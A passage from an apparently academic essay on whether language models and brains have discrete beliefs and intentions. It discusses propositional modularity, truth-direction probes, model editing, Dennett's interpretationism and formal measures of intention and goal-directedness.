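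A stricter test can deal with this. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) presents the view that one thing directly causes another if and only if some possible intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stayed fixed. For Clouseau, the test is to remove the train belief while keeping the hotel belief idle. If he no longer draws the conclusion, the train belief caused it. But this test requires that the two beliefs can be set separately. Stich's objection shows why it is hard to do without functionally discrete states, as Clark wanted to do.

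### Does common sense include a theory of the machinery?

Egan accepts that people think of beliefs as separate inner causes, but denies that this tells us anything about how a network or brain must be organised. Ramsey and colleagues argue that because a network has no discrete part for a proposition, its representation of that proposition can't cause anything. Egan says this argument needs the further premise that only discrete parts can be causes, which Ramsey and colleagues never argue for.

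Her analogy is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat it as a distinct cause of the disease, but the chemical structure that makes it up need not be a significant unit in the laws of chemistry. Likewise, psychology could treat a belief as one thing even if the complicated state that makes it up is not a useful unit in a theory of networks. In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan similarly compares thought with money. Paper transactions can implement an exchange of money, and an architecture can implement separate beliefs without itself being divided into them.

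The gene is a weaker example than it seems, because biologists can now identify the exact letter of DNA that differs in people with the sickle-cell gene, and can change it. Egan is right that the sciences may describe the same cause in different vocabularies, but a cause that nobody could pick out or alter separately at any level would be harder to accept. People who say that Clouseau used his belief about the train and not the one about the hotel are claiming that some difference in Clouseau makes this true.

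Egan bases her account of what people assume about intentional states partly on psychology. By the age of six or seven, children understand belief, desire and intention, and she knows of no evidence that they have any opinion about how such states are built. On her account, common sense requires only that the states be internal, have content and cause behaviour in the expected ways. These requirements still exclude a robot she imagines, which behaves just like a person because Martian scientists move its limbs and speech organs by remote control. People could predict its behaviour by pretending that it had beliefs, but no beliefs of its own would be causing that behaviour. She compares this to a killing under hypnosis, for which a court would be more likely to blame the hypnotist.

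She also thinks that Henry's forgetting affects more of his beliefs than the original story suggests. In her version, Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, so he must also have lost the beliefs that he has unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, likewise argues that everyday beliefs are moderately dependent on one another but still somewhat discrete. If they are right, a system that could change one belief without changing any others would not be behaving like a person.

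In his reply to Clark, Stich withdraws the comparison with phlogiston that he and his co-authors had used against William Lycan. He now thinks that when a theory is badly wrong about something, there may be no correct answer to whether its words still refer to anything. The claim that beliefs do not exist would then probably be neither true nor false. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, adds that philosophers, himself included, had been making claims about what ordinary people think without doing the research.

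### Activations are fleeting and beliefs last

Egan answers the objection that activations are too short-lived to be beliefs by saying that active and standing beliefs need not be the same kind of state. Current activations could explain an active belief, while connection strengths and the history of learning that produced them could explain a standing one. She notes that the rival theory has a similar difficulty. A mind that stored a separate sentence for each of a person's beliefs would need far too many, so Fodor allowed that some beliefs are only dispositions to produce a sentence when needed.

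The four-unit example can be adapted to show how weights could hold separate standing states. Suppose four input units are connected to one output unit with the weights (2.5, 0.5, 2.5, 0.5), which is again 3*v₁* + 2*v₂*. A question about the train arrives as the pattern *v₁* and produces an output of 3, while a question about the hotel arrives as *v₂* and produces 2. Between questions no unit is active, but the weights remain. Subtracting 3*v₁* from them changes all four weights, but only the output for the train changes, falling to 0, while the output for the hotel stays at 2.

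These two dispositions use exactly the same weights and are perfectly separable, which Ramsey and colleagues had thought impossible in a distributed network.

Their point that a network has only one pattern of activation at a time matters less if that pattern can be the sum of several states, as *a* is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the criticism that networks like theirs, which pass signals in only one direction, are too weak to explain even short-term memory, so an argument about them may not apply to networks capable of human thought.

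### Directions for truth

The arithmetic proves only that a hidden discrete code is possible. Ramsey and colleagues had asked for a reason to think that networks actually contain one, and research on language models now provides some evidence. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews the search for a "truth direction", a direction in a model's activations that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. To find it, researchers train a probe on the model's activations for true statements, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", and false ones, such as "Russia is smaller than Hungary".

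Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had some success with this in 2023, using affirmative statements. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that the resulting classifier failed to generalise to statements containing "not", so it had not learned to detect truth in general. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later found a clear linear structure for truth and falsity in sufficiently large models. The structure generalised across sets of statements, and they could change whether a model treated a statement as true by intervening on it.

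Work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests why the early probes failed. They found two directions, which together form what they call a truth subspace. One is a general truth direction, and the other is sensitive to polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated). Suppose the general direction, *v₁*, has strength 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, and the other, *v₂*, has strength 3 for true affirmative and false negated statements and −3 for the rest. A simple probe trained only on affirmative statements would learn the combination that best separates true from false among them, 2*v₁* + 3*v₂*.

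| Statement | Activation | General direction | Probe trained on affirmative statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is bigger than the Vatican (true) | 2*v₁* + 3*v₂* | 2 | 13 |
| Russia is smaller than Hungary (false) | −2*v₁* − 3*v₂* | −2 | −13 |
| Russia is not smaller than Hungary (true) | 2*v₁* − 3*v₂* | 2 | −5 |
| China is not bigger than the Vatican (false) | −2*v₁* + 3*v₂* | −2 | 5 |

If a positive reading means "true", the general direction classifies every statement correctly. The other probe classifies affirmative statements with very high confidence but gets both negated ones wrong. A probe can therefore fail badly even when the information it was meant to detect is present.

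Even a perfect truth direction would not store beliefs separately, because all statements share it and the rest of the activation has to specify what each statement is about. In Fodor's terms, it is more like the relation of believing than the sentence believed. It could help show that a model takes the keys to be in the refrigerator, but it doesn't provide a separate state for that belief.

It may not even pick out belief. Friedman and Duede list four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for a representation to count as a belief: it should be generally accurate, cohere with the model's other representations, work across different subjects, and guide what the model does. The later results support accuracy and generality, but Simon Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence unclear on whether the representation guides the model's behavior.

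Friedman and Duede also point out that the label "widely believed by experts" would fit most of the same statements as "true". They are more worried about acceptance, Bratman's term for treating something as settled for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. An engineer who is unsure whether a beam is sound may plan as if it were weak, because a mistake could kill someone. The engineer would stop assuming this if nothing were at stake, whereas a belief should change only with the evidence. Distinguishing acceptance from belief would take experiments that vary the stakes and the evidence separately, and a set of sentences labelled true or false varies neither.

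### Changing one fact

Model editing comes closer to Henry's case. It changes a network's weights so that the network gives a new answer to one factual question. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues altered a single weight matrix in a language model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then used the new location when writing other text about the tower, not only when answering the original question.

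In its simplest form, such an edit works like the subtraction from the four weights above. Let *W* be a matrix of weights, *k* the activation pattern that stands for the subject of the fact, and *y* the output that the editor wants for it. The new weights are

*W′* = *W* + (*y* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ/(*k·k*)

The pattern *k* now produces exactly *y*. For any other pattern *q*, the output changes by (*y* − *Wk*)(*k·q*)/(*k·k*). This change is zero if *q* is at right angles to *k*, and grows with the overlap between them. If *k* is *v₁*, the answer for *v₂* doesn't change, but the answer for *u* shifts by 71% of the full amount. Whether one fact can be changed alone therefore depends on how the network arranges its patterns, not just on whether they share weights.

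Later methods try to control these side effects. *AlphaEdit* (2025), by Junfeng Fang and colleagues, collects activation patterns for knowledge that should stay the same, then restricts the edit to changes that barely affect those patterns. This protects other facts only so far as the collected patterns represent them. Wanli Yang and colleagues found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) that many reported successes depended on lenient tests, in which the model received part of the correct answer while producing its own. With more realistic questions, average success fell from over 95% to under 40%, and the methods broke down after a long series of edits.

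Sometimes an edit changes too little. If Henry learns that the keys are in the refrigerator, he should also come to believe that they are cold and in the kitchen. Roi Cohen and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) that editing methods often changed the target fact without changing others that followed from it. By Egan's standard, such an edit fails to change the belief. The edited weights may store something closer to an answer to a group of questions about one subject than to a belief.

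In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing, a method for locating facts in a model, was almost no help in choosing the best layers to edit when changing those facts. The method corrupts the model's input and then restores activations one place at a time to see which of them bring back the correct answer. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

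This counts against a localised store for each fact, but not against functional discreteness. It also makes successful edits harder to interpret. An edit in another layer may leave the old information in place and add something that overrides it later in the computation. Henry would then still have his old memory, along with a new one that always overrode it.

### How much propositional modularity survives

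Distributed states can meet two of the three conditions of propositional modularity, since they can have content and help cause behaviour. Researchers can say what some directions in a model's activations represent, and changing them changes what the model does, though it is less clear that these states are beliefs.

The evidence for discreteness is weaker and depends on the kind of discreteness. Henry's case requires that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time. Edited language models partly meet this requirement. An edit can change one answer and leave most others the same, but it may also change answers about unrelated facts or fail to change answers about related ones. People's own beliefs depend so much on one another that perfect separation would be too strict a standard, and the failure to draw obvious consequences is the more serious shortcoming.

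Clouseau's case requires that one stored fact can be used in an inference while another is not. Changing a model's answer about the train doesn't reveal whether the model used the fact about the train to conclude that the butler was lying. To find out, a researcher would have to intervene on the two facts separately while the model was drawing that conclusion.

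## The view that a pattern in behaviour is enough

*True Believers*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, distinguishes two views of belief. Realists think having a belief is like having a virus, which depends on what is inside the body, so someone who guesses from the symptoms can be wrong. Interpretationists think it is like having style, which depends on how a person dresses and carries themselves, so no blood test could detect it.

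Dennett saw some truth in both. In a passage that *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes, he calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but adds that one can discern it only by adopting a certain strategy for predicting behaviour, which he named the intentional stance. Someone who adopts this stance towards a chess computer treats it as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and so predicts that it will take an undefended rook. Working out the move from the program (the design stance) or from the currents in the circuits (the physical stance) would take far longer. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail is a believer.

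Dennett tells a story in *The intentional stance* about a Martian who can predict everything people do from physics alone. A man phones home to say that he is bringing his boss to dinner, and his wife asks him to pick up some wine. An Earthling who overhears this predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian reaches the same answer by calculating the car's whole path, including how it slows at an intersection and so avoids a collision. To the Martian, the Earthling's success looks like magic. Dennett thinks the Martian has missed something real, because the man would still have brought wine home if he had taken many other routes or gone to many other shops.

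### The program that wanted its queen out

A system can have such a pattern without having a part that corresponds to it. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes Dennett's account of a chess program. The designer of a rival program said of it, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually expect to chase that queen around the board. The program represented many things explicitly, but none of its representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Dennett called such features emergent in an innocent sense, meaning that the program as a whole has them although no part does.

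Dennett (1989) argues in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia* that a good rule of thought need not be written down inside a thinker, just as the principles of aerodynamics need not be written down inside a bird's wing. Evolution or learning can shape a system to respect the rule anyway. He expected neural networks to have many features of this kind. He also describes networks in which one unit is active whenever the subject is dogs, while other units seem to respond to nothing in particular. Disabling the "dog" unit hardly affects the network's ability to recognise dogs, but disabling the apparently meaningless units stops the network from working.

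Cummins agrees that it is common and useful to describe the chess program in this way, but he wants to know what makes the description fit. The program may consider its lowest-rated pieces first and turn to the queen only when it finds no acceptable move with the others. If it rates moves by how aggressive they are, few opening moves will be acceptable and it will get to the queen too soon. Alternatively, its tactics for controlling the centre may be poor, and good opponents may exploit them until only the queen can protect the knights. In that case, the early queen moves depend on the opponents as much as on the program.

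Cummins denies that the program would believe it should bring the queen out early even if a programmer had written an explicit instruction to do so. The program would execute the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches without representing any rule about stretching. It has something closer to beliefs about where the pieces are, because it stores their positions and can use them as premises in reasoning. A program that could learn could also revise such representations in light of evidence.

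These cases are weaker objections to Dennett's view than they seem, because the three programs would not behave alike in every game. The program with poor tactics would keep its queen at home against weak opponents, who would fail to exploit those tactics, while the program with the explicit instruction would bring its queen out against anybody. Cummins's requirements for belief also affect behaviour. A player that really believes the queen should come out early can draw conclusions from this belief, and may change its mind after losing ten games. An interpretationist can require this flexibility before attributing a belief, without asking which part of the system carries the belief.

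### When is a pattern real?

People see faces in clouds, so Dennett needs a way to tell real patterns from imagined ones. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of it, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows regular stripes with a few dots out of place, the rule for the stripes plus a list of the exceptions takes fewer bits, so the stripes are a real pattern.

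Information theory gives the size of the saving. If each dot has a probability *q* of having the wrong colour, independently of the others, the exceptions take on average at least

*H(q)* = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

bits per dot. Leaving aside the few bits that state the rule, a picture with 1% of its dots wrong needs about 73 bits. With 10% wrong it needs about 422, and with 25% about 730. At 50% it needs all 900, and the stripes have disappeared into noise. Similarly, saying that a woman wants milk and believes the shop is open can be a good short description of her behaviour even if she sometimes stays at home.

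Two people may find different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions. Dennett accepts that two interpreters could likewise attribute substantially different beliefs to a person and predict their behaviour equally well, and that no deeper fact would make one of them right. In *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, Brons (2019) extends this comparison of beliefs to patterns, arguing that a report of someone's belief describes the belief without specifying its exact content. He says no description can fully capture how rich and specific a person's beliefs are.

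### Interpreting someone from scratch

Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how one could work out a person's attitudes with no prior knowledge of them, a task both called radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter meets a stranger, Kurt, who tends to say "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. To work out what Kurt means, the interpreter must assume something about what he believes, and to work out what he believes, the interpreter must assume something about what he means. Davidson's solution is to assume that Kurt is mostly right and mostly consistent, and then find the meanings and beliefs that best fit everything he says. He thought this assumption was more than convenient, because mistakes are possible only against a background of true beliefs. He also thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything a speaker believes.

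Lewis allowed the interpreter more evidence. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including those about his brain, and asked what those facts imply about Karl's beliefs, desires and language. He thought the right interpretation is the one that best satisfies general principles, for example that Karl mostly believes what his evidence supports and does what his beliefs and desires make reasonable. But Lewis also thought that beliefs and desires are inner states with particular causal roles, so he only partly agreed with Dennett. Davidson is closer to Dennett, but he thought only creatures with a language have beliefs, whereas Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards a thermostat.

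Eric Schwitzgebel describes the pattern in more detail. On his view, believing that there is beer in the fridge means having most of the dispositions that people associate with that belief. Someone who believes it tends to say that there is beer if asked, go to the fridge when they want one, conclude that they needn't buy more, and feel surprised if the fridge is empty. If a person has only some of these dispositions, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they believe it. Because the dispositions include feelings as well as actions, a machine that only behaved in the right ways would lack some of them.

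### Do language models have the pattern?

Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They judge an explanation of behaviour by whether its predictions are accurate, cover many different circumstances and are easy to derive. The idea that an apple falls because it wants to is easy to apply but predicts almost nothing, since nobody can say in advance when the apple will want to fall. The idea that a friend wants coffee predicts that the friend will buy some, stop after several cups and may want more tomorrow.

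Suppose a user tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model may answer that Lu does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation would refer to the training data and learned weights, but it would be hard to use to predict the answer. It is much easier to predict the answer by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has some general beliefs about such professors. Attributing beliefs can help with prediction even if the model makes something up. A model that states without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard will probably also place Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers were wildly inconsistent on every subject, however, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

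Lederman and Mahowald also argue that the way language models use new names suggests they may have intentions. Some critics compare a model to a printing press, whose words mean something only because human authors meant something by them. Lederman and Mahowald think this could be true even of most new sentences that a model writes. But when they asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a real historical figure, it came up with "Marion Starlight" and described a life that matched Robespierre's. No author in the training data had used that name for Robespierre, so the name could not have inherited its reference from them. According to a standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to somebody. That theory could explain the case unchanged if GPT-4 had such an intention.

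The intention might instead belong to the user, who asked for the name. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still refer to Robespierre even if a random process had produced the same request. A sceptic is most likely to disagree here, because anyone who doubts that the model has intentions can also doubt that a name refers to anyone when no person was involved in the exchange. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that one could deny that the new name refers, and they claim only that such cases provide some evidence of attitudes. They stress that interpretationism requires neither a particular neuron for each attitude nor consciousness.

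In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from ChatGPT's visible behaviour, that it has a mind much like a human one. ChatGPT answers questions, makes suggestions and corrects its mistakes. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and so believes those things. Answering is also an action, and actions require intentions, which bring goals with them. Cappelen and Dever say they are not offering a theory of what mental states are. They treat ChatGPT's behaviour as strong evidence of mental states, just as a knife in someone's hand beside a corpse is strong evidence of murder. Their argument is therefore compatible with any of the three positions on what an intention is, though they doubt that studying a model's internals can reveal its mental states.

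Cappelen and Dever's case depends on people being good at recognising minds. They put human accuracy well above 99%, since hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine. But that record comes from a world where almost everything that talked was a person. They consider the objection that people may be detecting something that merely tends to accompany a mind, and reply that readers of fiction readily attribute minds to creatures with very strange bodies. This reply addresses strange bodies but not the more relevant problem that training on human writing could make a system sound like a person whether or not it had a mind.

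### The machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine intended to refute the idea that the right behaviour is enough for intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as its programmers, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. Even if it wrote "I'm going to change your mind about this", it would have no plan for doing so.

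Nobody could build Block's machine. If a person could type any of 1,000 sensible things at each turn, the programmers would need 1,000²⁷, or 10⁸¹, conversations to cover 27 turns, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So the example gives no practical reason to suspect that other people are look-up tables. But interpretationism is meant as a definition of belief, and a machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample to it.

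Lederman and Mahowald discuss ELIZA, an early chatbot that can seem to have a mind. They say that treating ELIZA as a look-up table predicts its behaviour better than attributing beliefs to it, because the look-up table approach explains its mistakes. The problem for interpretationists is that Block's machine would make no such mistakes until the hour was up. Predicting its next line from the way it works would require searching its enormous table, whereas supposing that it has beliefs and desires would make prediction easy. By Lederman and Mahowald's three standards, it would seem to have attitudes, at least for an hour.

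An interpretationist can accept this result or add a condition. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests one in connection with animals. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and a single mechanism is unlikely to explain all those cases and no others. The idea that the animal wants food therefore unifies facts that nothing else unifies. One simple mechanism already unifies a thermostat's behaviour. Block's machine also uses one simple procedure for everything, so this condition might exclude it. The condition's implications for a language model are less clear. The model also runs the same computation for every word, but its learned weights do very different things on different inputs.

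Cappelen and Dever have an easier reply because they treat behaviour only as evidence. The possibility of Block's machine shows that the evidence could mislead, just as an innocent person could be holding the knife. A sceptic would have to identify what the machine lacks and then show that language models lack it too.

Block's machine stores each conversation separately, and a programmer could delete any one of them without changing the rest, so discreteness is not what it lacks. The example may show that facts about the inside of a system matter, but ruling out giant look-up tables is a far weaker requirement than demanding a separate state for every belief.

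### Can a pattern cause anything?

People say that the woman walked to the shop because she wanted milk. If her desire is just a pattern in what she does, and the walk is part of that pattern, it is hard to see how the desire could have caused the walk. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) contrasts Dennett's view with strong realism, on which beliefs are internal states that cause actions. It defends Dennett on the grounds that there isn't sufficient reason to accept strong realism and that common sense isn't committed to it.

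Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A van with a heavy load on its roof may overturn on a bend because its centre of gravity is too high. This explanation is true and useful even though no part of the van is its centre of gravity. An engineer can prevent the accident by lowering the centre of gravity, but only by moving the load, and the load and the rest of the van are what push on the wheels. Similarly, an interpretationist can say that the woman's brain causes her movements, while her desire explains why so many different states of her brain would have sent her to the shop. Davidson combined interpretation with causes in another way. He held that each particular mental event is also a physical event, which can cause an action, even though no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones.

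These replies deal well with a desire that explains behaviour in general, but they have more trouble with Inspector Clouseau, who may have used only one of his two relevant beliefs to conclude that the butler is lying. His behaviour shows the patterns of both beliefs. An interpretationist can look for other differences, such as which reason Clouseau gives when asked, or whether his confidence drops when he hears that the train was running after all. If no test separated the two beliefs, Dennett would have to say that there was no fact about which one Clouseau used. A representationalist could still hope to find the answer in Clouseau's brain.

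### Testing for an intention by guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into an exact definition of what it is to intend an outcome. The basic test is whether the agent would act differently if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were certain to grow without water. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, since he would still have started the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

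To state this exactly, they use a causal influence model, a diagram of causes and effects in which some variables are an agent's decisions and others measure how well things go for it (its utility). Let *π* be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let *π′* be an alternative. Let *Y* be a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if, for some alternative *π′*,

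expected utility of *π* ≤ expected utility of *π′* with *Y* guaranteed

and no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. "Guaranteed" means that the outcomes in *Y* turn out as they would have under *π*. The full definition also restricts the guarantee to the smallest set of circumstances that will do, so that an agent doesn't count as intending something that would have happened by luck.

The clause about smaller sets matters when someone has several reasons. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes. Suppose each of these is worth 2 to her and the gift costs her 3. Giving is then worth 6 − 3 = 3. If she kept the money and still received one benefit, she would have only 2, so she would still give. If she still received any two, she would have 4, so she would keep the money. Each benefit belongs to a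 pair that would change her choice, so she intends all three. The charity also sends her a newsletter, which is worth nothing to her. Adding it to the benefits she would receive anyway never changes her choice, so she doesn't intend to receive it.

This definition refers to the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect. Because these beliefs are hard to inspect in an AI system, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the outcome becomes guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy after every possible change to its environment and departs from its usual policy only for a strictly better one. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, if at all.

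They apply the behavioural version to a program that learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program carried on to the end as before, so it did not intend to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change its route. In a test with GPT-4, a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin, so by the definition it had intended to get the user to seek help.

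Another test shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. It is difficult to guarantee an outcome without changing anything else when a system responds to every word of its input.

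Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, as distinct from intentions about the future. Bratman's example of a video-game player who can hit only one of two targets shows why the difference matters. If the hit he would score were guaranteed anyway, he would have no reason to play, so by their definition he intends it, which Bratman denies. The test can therefore show what an agent is acting for, but not that the agent has settled on a plan and will stick to it.

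### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start explicitly from Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. They measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row with cheese at one end, equally often on the left and on the right. It sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. Assign a utility of +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. A mouse that wants cheese may be more or less competent, so the predictor can choose a number *β* for how consistently it pursues the goal. The predicted probability that the mouse goes to the cheese is then

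*r* = *e*^*β* / (*e*^*β* + *e*^(−*β*))

When *β* is 0 this is one half, and it approaches 1 as *β* grows. These predictions assume as little as possible about the mouse beyond its average success. If the mouse really goes to the cheese with probability *p*, on whichever side the cheese is, then MacDermott and colleagues' formula becomes

goal-directedness = max over *β* of [*p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*)] − ln(1/2)

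The part in square brackets is the average logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what the mouse actually did. Subtracting ln(1/2) compares this with guessing at random. The best prediction sets *r* equal to *p*. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 90% of the time, this means *β* = ln 3, and the score is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ −0.095 − 0.230 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

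| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best *β* | Average log probability | Goal-directedness (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 90% | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | −0.33 | 0.37 |
| 100% | infinite | 0 | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues work out the 80% and 100% cases and get the same values. The same calculation applies to Dennett's dots. In a picture with 10% of its dots wrong, knowing about the stripes saves 0.53 bits (0.37 nats) per dot. The mouse's goal is a pattern in its choices in the same sense that the stripes are a pattern in the picture.

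A mouse that goes to the cheese only 10% of the time also scores 0.37, because it avoids cheese as predictably as the other mouse seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, since a *β* half as large gives the same predictions. The score is zero for any goal that the system cannot affect.

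They also tested the measure on agents in a small grid world with a cliff, where wind sometimes blew the agent off course. Scores fell as the agents' moves became more random. They also fell when the researchers enlarged the goal area, since success is then weaker evidence that an agent is trying. But when the researchers searched for whichever goal best predicted the agent's moves, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest squares of the goal area, so it looked strongly directed at those squares, although the whole area was rewarded.

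A goal-directedness score depends heavily on what the researcher chooses to measure. If a goal can be about a system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its goal can be described as acting in exactly that way. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little. A low score may also mean only that the researcher did not think of the right goal. They suggest that examining how a network works could help with such problems, but they considered that research too immature when they wrote.

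### Is there a fact about how goal-directed something is?

Rajcic and Søgaard think measures of this kind show less than they are meant to. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), they vary the mouse example. If there is no cheese, every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally, and so is a stone that cannot move. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every choice is again optimal. Under this definition, almost anything seems to count as pursuing a goal.

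The formula handles these cases better than the informal definition does. If all choices lead to equally good results, assuming that the mouse wants cheese predicts its moves no better than chance, so the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard recognise this, but object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so that all behaviours are equally goal-directed. But a score of zero means that none of them is goal-directed, which seems the right answer. The black hole case is slightly harder. A researcher who recorded which side the mouse fell in from might find that it always chose the left, and could credit it with the goal of doing so. Whether the score is zero then depends on which variables the researcher chooses, as MacDermott and colleagues had warned.

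In another example, two mice smell the same cheese and respond to each other's moves. Each mouse's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a causal diagram of their choices contains a loop, which the measure doesn't allow. Game theory offers ways to handle this, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One could treat the first mouse's habits as part of the second's environment and measure the second as before, but the result would leave out how each mouse adapts to the other. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent.

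Their most serious objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or relief from hunger. If all the cheese it ever meets is yellow, "cheese" and "something yellow" predict its behaviour equally well and get the same score. Researchers can separate such goals by changing the environment, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the cheese away from the corner. Offering the mouse a yellow block would similarly test whether it wants something yellow. But some distinctions will always remain untested, and some questions, such as whether the mouse wants mozzarella or only a particular brand of it, may have no answer.

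Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective quantity. They argue that a score measures how well a particular model fits a system, not a property the system has on its own. They doubt that probes can find goals inside a network, and they propose observing how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with several agents. They are open to using the existing measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions.

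Much of this is compatible with Dennett, who never claimed that there is only one correct interpretation. A quantity that depends on a choice can still be objective once someone has made the choice. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are objective. Likewise, anyone who uses the same goal, options and environment will find that the 90% mouse scores 0.37. But researchers cannot compare scores from different set-ups as if they were on one scale. A mouse that always takes the only path to the cheese scores at most 0.69 if it chooses between two directions and up to 1.39 if it chooses among four, though it may want the cheese equally in both cases.

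## The search for intentions in the human brain

Hardly anyone doubts that people have intentions. If having an intention requires a separate internal state, human brains must contain such states. Neuroscientists have been looking for them since at least the early 1980s.

### Timing an intention

Benjamin Libet and colleagues reported the best-known experiment in *Time of conscious intention to act in relation to onset of cerebral activity* (1983). People flicked a wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a clock, and afterwards said what the clock had shown when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before a voluntary movement. It began on average 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, according to Libet (1999). People placed the urge at about 200 milliseconds before the movement, so the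 brain activity began about a third of a second before the reported urge.

The result became famous as a challenge to free will, but it also raises the question of which event is the intention. If the intention is the readiness potential, it begins before the person knows about it. If it is the conscious urge, it comes too late to start the process that ends in the movement.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene proposed a model in 2012 in which neither event is a decision to move. In each short time step *Δt*, a level of activity *x* changes by

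*Δx* = (*I* − *kx*)*Δt* + random noise

Here *I* is a weak constant push towards moving and *k* sets how fast activity leaks away. Without noise, *x* would settle at *I*/*k*, just below the threshold for movement, so the person moves only when random fluctuations carry *x* over it. Averaging many recordings that end in a movement then shows a slow rise, although nothing at the start of the rise determined when the person would move. Uithol and colleagues take the model to show that an apparently discrete event can come from an entirely continuous process. But the model explains only the timing of the movement. It assumes that the participants had already agreed to flick a wrist at some point, and that agreement is closer to Bratman's idea of an intention than the urge is.

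Lau, Rogers and colleagues (2004) looked for where intentions occur in the brain rather than when. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. People moved at their own pace while attending either to their intention or to the movement. Attending to the intention increased activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. This result links the area to noticing an intention, which may not be the same as having one.

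### Reading a hidden choice

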